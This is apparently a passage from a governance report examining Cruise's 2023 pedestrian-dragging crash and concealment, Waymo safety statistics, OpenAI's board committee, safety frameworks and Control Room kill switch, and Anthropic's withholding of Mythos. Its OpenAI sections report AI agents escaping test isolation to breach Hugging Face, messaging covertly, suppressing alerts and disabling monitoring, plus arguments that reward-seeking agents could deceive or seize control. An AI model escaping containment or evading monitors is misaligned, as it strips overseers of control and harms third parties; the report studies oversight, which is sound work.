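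Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA the same afternoon, but the DMV received its copy only ten days later, after asking for it. A paralegal drafted the written report that NHTSA required within a day, and it left out the dragging. The ten-day report, which no lawyer reviewed, stated that there was nothing new.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and the omission. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service in other states too. Vogt resigned in November, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff in December.

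Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership", an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a crisis response with "no captain of the ship". Over 200 people had joined the online war room, and the executives closed it within a day. But the lawyers did not find enough evidence that anyone had meant to mislead regulators.

Ten months later, in a settlement described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. A company may admit to a charge partly to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't show what any one employee intended. Still, Quinn Emanuel had worked for Cruise and GM and had not interviewed the regulators, so directors who treated its finding on intent as final would have been too reassured.

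Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. It paid $500,000 in the criminal case and $1.5 million to NHTSA, which also made it disclose that four earlier crash reports had needed correcting. The utilities commission fined it $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024). Losing its permits cost Cruise far more because it stopped the business.

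### What reached General Motors

| Date | Event | What GM's directors could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise's leaders learn of the dragging and keep the fleet running | Not public whether anyone told them |
| 6 October | Forbes reports a city politician's claim that the car dragged the woman 20 feet | The claim, from the press |
| 16 October | NHTSA opens an investigation into Cruise cars and pedestrians | That it covered four incidents |
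| 24 October | The DMV suspends the permits | The accusation that Cruise had left out the dragging |
| 25 October to January 2024 | Quinn Emanuel investigates | The lawyers' spoken updates to the boards of Cruise and GM, whose content is not public |

From 6 October, a GM director could have asked whether the car had dragged someone without needing an inside source. Nobody outside the company knows whether any director asked. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noticed that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. They wrote that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM" and gave no names or dates for the conversations between the two companies. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reported that GM blamed poor leadership for the mishandling when the report came out. That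 may be right, but the investigation had hardly examined GM.

GM's attention seems to have helped in one episode. Around the start of November, GM urged Cruise to give a fuller account in its 30-day report to NHTSA. One of Cruise's lawyers thought this was unnecessary, but after more urging from GM, Cruise added a sentence about the car "pulling the individual forward".

After its crashes, Boeing adopted a rule that serious incidents must be reported to the board within a day. Under a similar rule, GM would have heard by the evening of 3 October, though perhaps in the version that Cruise was giving reporters. Directors can guard against this by asking for the original record, in this case a 45-second video, and for a description from an engineer who has studied it. They can also decide beforehand who may keep a fleet running after a serious injury. At Cruise, the two executives who kept the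 fleet running were also under pressure to expand.

### Why the money stopped

On 10 December 2024 GM ended its funding for robotaxis, citing the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive" market (GM, 2024). Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, who had championed the business, told analysts, "It's quite a bit of capital" (RetailWire, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*, 2024). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year (S&P Global, *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*). Cruise's engineers would work instead on driver assistance for private cars, such as GM's hands-off system Super Cruise.

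None of these reasons is about safety, but the crash probably strengthened them, because Cruise lost a year of driverless service while Waymo kept expanding. GM could not recover the $10 billion it had already lost, so that loss was not a reason to continue or to stop. The decision depended on whether spending another billion dollars a year would give Cruise a good enough chance of catching up. The directors' discussion of that question is not public.

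### Whether the public lost a benefit

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the strongest evidence that driverless cars can prevent injuries. In early studies, Waymo researchers led by Kusano compared its cars' crashes with those of human drivers, first over 7.1 million driverless miles and then over 56.7 million. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that Waymo did with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo now updates its comparison regularly, and the latest covers driving up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

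| Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Human crash rates in earlier research | 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 55% fewer reported to police |
| 25.3 million | Insured drivers in the same areas | 88% fewer claims for damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| 25.3 million | Insured drivers of the newest cars | 86% fewer claims for damage, 90% fewer for injury |
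| 271.3 million | Human drivers on similar streets in the same cities | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

In the latest comparison, Waymo had three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

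Waymo wrote or co-wrote all four comparisons, so they call for some caution. But federal rules require it to report its crashes, and it publishes the list so others can repeat the work. The human figures are less complete, because drivers don't report every crash. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, its advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, so any that go unreported make human drivers look safer than they are.

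*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines which types of crash driverless cars have, across all the companies that report them. The pattern fits Waymo's finding of large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. Because the paper doesn't use mileage, it can't show how often the cars crash.

The data are weaker on deaths and on other kinds of road. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause only three or four even over 271 million miles. Analysts quoted in Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city streets that Waymo has mapped in advance.

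None of this shows that Cruise was equally safe. In the most direct comparison, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed more often. They warned that the samples were too small to settle which was safer. Cruise's cars might have improved, but in 2023 there was no good evidence that they were preventing injuries.

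If Cruise had matched Waymo's safety record and driven a million miles a week, a generous assumption, it would have prevented about ten serious crashes a year, since Waymo's figures imply about 0.2 fewer per million miles. Even if each crash would have killed someone, preventing them would be worth about $100 million a year at $10 million per life, a tenth of the $1 billion a year GM saved by stopping. To justify that spending on safety grounds, Cruise would have needed to drive about ten million miles a week. Waymo was driving just over four million in early 2026. This estimate leaves out minor injuries and the value of the rides, but it also assumes that nobody else would have carried those passengers.

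The public probably lost little that anyone had measured when General Motors closed Cruise. The possible loss is in the future, because a second large competitor might have brought safe robotaxis to more cities sooner and at lower fares.

### Learning from small fleets

The harm on 2 October was terrible for one person, but it could not spread, because a car can hit only the people near it. The crash was visible within minutes, and the company could keep every other car in the garage while engineers found the cause. These conditions made withdrawing possible, and they are why starting with a small fleet makes sense.

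Over five million miles, human drivers on Waymo's routes would have about 19 crashes with injuries, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about three. A company can detect a difference that large before it runs thousands of cars. Serious injuries take longer to measure. Human drivers cause a crash with a serious injury about once in five million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it did better. Cruise was planning to enter several more cities after about a third of that distance.

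Each stage of a rollout should therefore depend on results from the last. A company can begin with a safety driver in the car, remove the driver on a few streets, and add streets, hours and passengers only while the injury rate stays below a limit set in advance. After any injury, it should stop and investigate before expanding. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by keeping safety drivers, or by making its cars wait for a remote worker's approval before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Staff at the remote centre in Arizona had the car's video within seconds.

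A small fleet limits the harm a flaw can cause, but this protection weakens as the fleet grows. All 950 cars had the same flaw, and a bad update sent to 100,000 cars at once could cause thousands of crashes in an hour. A company that wants to limit harm also has to release each update in stages.

Warehouse and delivery robots resemble robotaxis in this respect. A tumour-detection device does too, if a few hospitals try it first and doctors check its results against their own. The insurer's travel-claims agent from the NACD section is also similar, because each mistake affects one customer and a clerk can reverse it. CV-screening software is a harder case, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and the harm stays hidden unless the company looks for it.

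Character.AI's chatbots fell outside this group in practice, though they could have been tested on a few hundred adults first. The product reached millions of accounts, and the alleged harm built up in private conversations over months. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon fits the group even less. The first serious failure might kill thousands of people, so a company can't learn the failure rate by waiting for failures. If it has released the model for download, it can't recall the copies. Its board has to judge the danger from tests done before release, and decide who can stop the release if the tests go badly.

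## OpenAI: a board committee that can stop a release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a committee of directors that can stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, six months after its board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It later created a company that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him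 left the board.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff and the main investor could rebuild the company elsewhere, and the directors had told them very little about their reasons. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the board had acted because it lost trust in Altman, not because it was worried about product safety. The two accounts disagree about the motive, but in both the directors no longer believed what Altman told them.

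Altman initially sat on the new Safety and Security Committee but left in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until managers had dealt with its safety concerns. Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and employees are less likely to revolt over it.

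### What two attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a large stake in it, worth close to $200 billion a year later. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a loss for the public.

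The most important concession is that the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation alone appoints those directors, and it can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board and can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. It must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

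Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may weigh shareholders' interests, but OpenAI's directors must ignore them in safety decisions. This should make them reason more like Jones's planner, because they can no longer accept a risk that is worth taking only for profit. They can still approve a dangerous model in good faith, since the mission also includes benefits and a director might believe that delay would postpone cures.

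OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision. For example, monitoring its models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so managers might propose halving the monitoring to save money. The directors could count the saving if this were a budget decision, but not if it were a safety decision.

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

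This is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it caught a danger managers had missed. The lack of resistance could mean the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things that were easy to grant.

### The Preparedness Framework

The committee oversees decisions that managers make under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety framework. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the danger meets five criteria:

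1. It is plausible, so someone can describe how the capability would lead to the harm.
2. It is measurable, so tests can show how close a model is.
3. It is severe, as defined above.
4. It is new, meaning that nobody could do the same thing on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Its harm is immediate, or nobody could repair it.

Three capabilities qualify, and OpenAI has defined two levels for each. At the High level, a model makes an existing danger significantly worse. At the Critical level, it creates an unprecedented danger.

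| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon | Helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
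| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI is not allowed to release a High model until safeguards have reduced the danger enough. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if nobody plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so the rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

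The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the tests and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's top executives accept or reject it, and the board committee oversees their decision. The executives can therefore approve a model against the group's advice unless the committee stops them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says the company may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. But its own executives decide whether these conditions are met.

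Directors can use the framework to learn what harm a model might enable and whether anyone could undo it. The framework doesn't give them a probability of disaster, because its standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. The levels also don't depend on a model's benefits. If two models reach High in biology, they need the same safeguards, even if one might cure a disease and the other writes advertising.

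The Preparedness Framework doesn't cover harm below its threshold, though OpenAI has other safety rules for it. At least eight states have sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous advice, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A committee that looked only at the framework could miss the kind of harm that families alleged Character.AI caused.

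### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document designed to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's code for developers. It uses California's much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe under the new document but fall short of severe harm under the earlier one. The new document also covers manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model, and sets three tiers of danger for most risks. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as having done so. Managers must present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee.

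Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". The newer framework does not commit OpenAI to stopping development at the Critical level, makes outside testing optional, and applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models that only employees use. OpenAI (2026) answers that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how the company meets its legal duties.

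That answers the charge that OpenAI replaced its rules with weaker ones. But the two documents still differ legally, because SB 53's penalties apply to the framework that a developer publishes to comply with that law. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the other document, so it has less legal backing.

### Ten weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that models in a security test had left their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Over a weekend, about 700 AI agents copied several of Hugging Face's private code repositories and gained control of some of OpenAI's own research systems. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported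 it to the police.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been working separately were exchanging messages | A team noticed, but nobody understood the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity that responders linked to the security test | Advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
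| 4 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal server | Repaired the server |
| 7 July | No new sign that staff recognised | Resumed the security tests |

OpenAI had often stressed the importance of monitoring the models it uses internally. One of its methods uses software to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The company acknowledged that this monitoring had not been running on the tests in question.

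Nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this before July. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. If managers had been required to report every escape from a test environment within a day, as Boeing's managers now must with serious incidents, the committee could have asked questions in May, but only if someone had recognised the messages as an escape. The directors could have avoided relying on that judgement by asking for a report of every case in which a model did something its test environment should have prevented.

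The information the committee received could also matter in court, because losing control of a model is probably a mission-critical risk for a developer of frontier models. No court has considered whether OpenAI's directors had an adequate system for learning about that risk.

### Two pauses, two releases and a model held back

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

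| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| July | Stops research jobs in which its top models could run code or use tools that reach the internet, then restarts them one at a time |
| 18 August | Announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is holding back its largest planned training run |
| 28 August | Restarts the largest run |
| Early September | Releases Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
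| Before mid-November | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version |
| Mid-November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the August measures. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release. This kind of training rewards a model for good results. Engineers used the time to strengthen the test environments and extend monitoring. Some work on Astra continued under the strictest controls, while many other jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard.

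It is open to interpretation whether this satisfied the rule to halt development. OpenAI could argue that it set out new safeguards before it restarted the largest run. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising, since the Preparedness Framework still contained no standards for a Critical model when OpenAI put Astra in that category. The objection is fair, because the point of a safety framework is to settle the standard before the company has a valuable model waiting and can see what it loses with each week of delay. According to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra was on the market within about a month of the August finding, and the committee had the final say over its release.

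The September pause began after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The repaired environments had leaked again within weeks. OpenAI had learned of the July breach from its victim, but this time its own monitors found the problem and the company stopped work.

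OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, EconoTimes reported. The company said demanding stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed. Holding back a model costs sales, so the decision is stronger evidence of restraint than any of the published rules. But the report doesn't mention the committee, so the decision isn't evidence that the committee used its power.

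OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a Critical rating in cybersecurity and High ratings in biology and self-improvement, EconoTimes reported. In practice, a Critical rating means that OpenAI must decide its safeguards are good enough before it sells the model, though a director might reasonably have taken it to mean that the company would not sell the model at all.

### The November rules

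OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. According to EconoTimes, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's models try to break out of the test environments to find weaknesses. Before employees can use a model with the company's systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors catch unsafe actions. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, studies the alarms raised during employees' use and has outsiders test its most capable models. This resembles the staged rollout that would have suited Cruise. However, the first stage needs strong protection too, because a model in a laboratory can reach the internet if its isolation fails.

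OpenAI also wants a safety case for its research, meaning a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power. By November, every research job involving AI agents had to have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). An approved safety case may still be far less rigorous than aviation engineers would require, so directors should ask who approves the cases and whether that person also wants the research to go ahead.

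The same article describes Control Room, a system that can stop research jobs. Each job receives an identification number, and Control Room checks that the number is still valid whenever the job requests output from a model. If someone cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops. OpenAI's systems for customers have their own controls.

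The 35 seconds are counted only from the moment someone gives the order. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity, and staff were expected to pause the job if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A dangerous job could therefore run for an hour after being flagged. The November system shortens this delay in the most serious case by automatically pausing the work if a model reaches the internet.

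On 27 June, responders had seen the suspicious activity and advised against stopping the test, so a faster switch would not have helped. Expecting staff to pause a job unless they can prove the alarm is false might have helped, because they would have had to justify continuing.

OpenAI doesn't claim that its test environments are impossible to escape, and it says the stricter rules slow its releases. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI had reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

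Two days before OpenAI published the rules, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta called the breach one of "80 known incidents" and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices the state considers dangerous. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found similar problems and that the suit singles it out. No court has ruled on the claims. The committee is not the only outside check on OpenAI, since one of the two officials who approved the company's structure can also sue it.

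### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

| Who | What they can do | What they are known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards or more tests | Not public for particular models |
| OpenAI's executives | Approve, pause or hold back a model | Paused training twice |
| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | Formally requested two delays |
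| Foundation's board | Appoint and remove the company's directors | Appointed two new directors to the company's board |
| Attorneys general | Sue the company | California sued in November 2026 |

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is strong enough for its job. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation has hired people to give away money but has not appointed a chief executive. When a model has hundreds of internal test results, committee members who want to check a manager's claim about it may have to ask that manager for help.

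The people inside the company who could supply that help have also changed. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced a departure days before the Hugging Face breach. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each kind of risk now report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. This arrangement gives the committee fewer independent people to question, though one strong head of safety may be better than a separate team.

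Another problem is that the boards overlap. When Not For Private Gain wrote its report, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others were supposed to consider investors' interests when they discussed prices but disregard those interests when they discussed safety. The Foundation had also appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers, to both boards. The agreements require at least one more director who serves only the Foundation by the end of October 2026.

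The third complaint is that the Preparedness Framework is out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated the text in 17 months. The document did not mention that there were now two boards, or that the committee could stop a release.

OpenAI has addressed some of these problems. In August it promised to revise the framework, and the November rules cover much of what the old text left out. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet the requirement for a second director who votes only on the Foundation's board. Until 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He also helped develop the technique of using people's ratings to guide a model's training,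 which made ChatGPT's answers useful. This experience makes him better equipped than most directors to judge whether a safety test is meaningful.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee an expert but doesn't solve its lack of time. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has to stay out of all model evaluations and everything involving OpenAI. The committee still needs staff who can spend their days reading test results and talking to engineers.

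More changes could come if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive the sale. It has also asked whether OpenAI still stands by its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that comes close to building AGI first. A board would find that promise very hard to keep once public shareholders owned much of the company.

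### Christiano's 4% and 15%

On the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" from rapidly advancing AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano's argument starts with automated research. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he thinks it could take from several months to several years. After that, each improvement would produce more and better artificial researchers, which would make further improvements. He thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, six months could bring more progress in algorithms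 than the past nine years.

Companies also train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can. An agent might get more reward by deceiving people or taking control from them. Christiano sees recent incidents as evidence that this risk is more than theoretical. If a company built systems far more capable than people before solving this problem, he expects humanity would permanently lose control of them, and "most people could die".

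The speed is the least certain part. Korinek and colleagues found little acceleration by 2030 because they assumed that physical steps would hold research back. Christiano calls the existing evidence "very uncertain". The Hugging Face breach supports his claim that agents will get around restrictions, but the agents were working on a test of hacking ability, so the breach is weaker evidence that a model would seek power for its own ends.

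The two figures also imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the risk is 4% in the first year and 15% over three years, it is about 11.5% for the second and third years together, or nearly 6% a year.

In Jones's model, the highest acceptable risk of extinction in return for 10% annual growth is 4.9% for a curvature of 2 and 1.9% for a curvature of 3. Christiano's 15% is well above both, but it covers any permanent loss of control, including cases that some people would survive. If a third of those cases ended in extinction, the extinction risk would be about 5%, almost the same as the 4.9% limit. If AI also doubled life expectancy, the limit would be 29%, above even the full 15%. But the 15% covers only three years, while Jones's limits apply to the whole danger of adopting AI, so the comparison makes AI look safer than Christiano may think it is.

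The committee can't decide a release by comparing these numbers. Christiano's estimate is for the whole industry, and he describes it as a statement of his beliefs, without a model behind it. The directors need to know how much risk a particular OpenAI model adds, and whether a few months of work would reduce it. Christiano's estimate still gives them a reason to ask for strong evidence. If one of their own members thinks there is a one-in-seven chance of losing control within three years, finding no problems in testing is a weak argument for going ahead.

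### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A part-time committee depends heavily on employees who will tell it about problems. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

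A week later the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

Each of them gave a different explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face breach. In posts that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced, Korbak said managers had blamed how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by monitors. He said he had cleared the work with his managers and removed sensitive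 details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and said technical staff failed to remove her access when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described, and that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reprinted the statement, in which OpenAI also said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Korbak believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think.

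The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee can have good motives and still break a legitimate rule about secrets, and outside investigators do handle material that rivals or criminals would like to have. But the researchers wrote that policies for the investigation changed during it, which would make it hard to know what was allowed. The committee is one of the few bodies that could ask for the written rules and the messages to check OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear, and it has not said that it has done so.

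The effect on other employees may matter more than the three cases. The anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires would have given someone who understood the agents' messages in May a way to reach the board. But employees who have just seen three safety colleagues escorted out may not trust the channel, however well the company designed it.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to keep METR out, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

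Outside evaluators have less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

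The committee would benefit greatly if the assessors reported to it directly, because it would no longer have to rely only on managers for information. It could also ask the assessors what they had wanted to see but couldn't.

### Limits that would bind rivals too

Each pause slowed OpenAI in a race with other laboratories, and the company says it paused without knowing whether they were taking comparable care. At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that tries to do what people want could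 escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people understand.

The proposal would help the committee because OpenAI would lose less from a delay if rivals had to meet the same standard. But it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

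## Anthropic: a company that warns investors of existential risk

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has also had to decide how much danger to accept while competitors continue developing AI. Researchers who left OpenAI over safety concerns founded the company in 2021, and it sells the Claude models. In April 2026 its leaders withheld a new model from general release because of its capabilities. In October they invited the public to buy shares and wrote that the company's technology could threaten humanity.

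### Holding back Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

The case for doing this depends on timing. Attackers have to find a software flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. A model that helps with this work helps both sides, so it matters who gets it first.

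Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the people who maintain that software can fix 100 a week. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have 1,000 open flaws to exploit, and the last one closes after ten weeks. If the maintainers get it eight weeks early, only 200 flaws are open when attackers get the model, and those close within two weeks. The head start cuts exposure, measured as the total time flaws stay open after attackers get the model, by 96%. The real gain would be smaller, because many users install fixes late and some old software has nobody to maintain it. Organisations outside the programme also have to rely on others to fix the software they use.

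Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation supports keeping the model from the public, since attackers need exploits. The benefit to defenders is less certain, because they can't repair a flaw that nobody has found. Anthropic also had something to gain from the announcement, because calling a product too powerful to sell is very good advertising.

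On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. With this release, the company moved from restricting access to such a model to restricting its uses. Mythos itself was still not widely released that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

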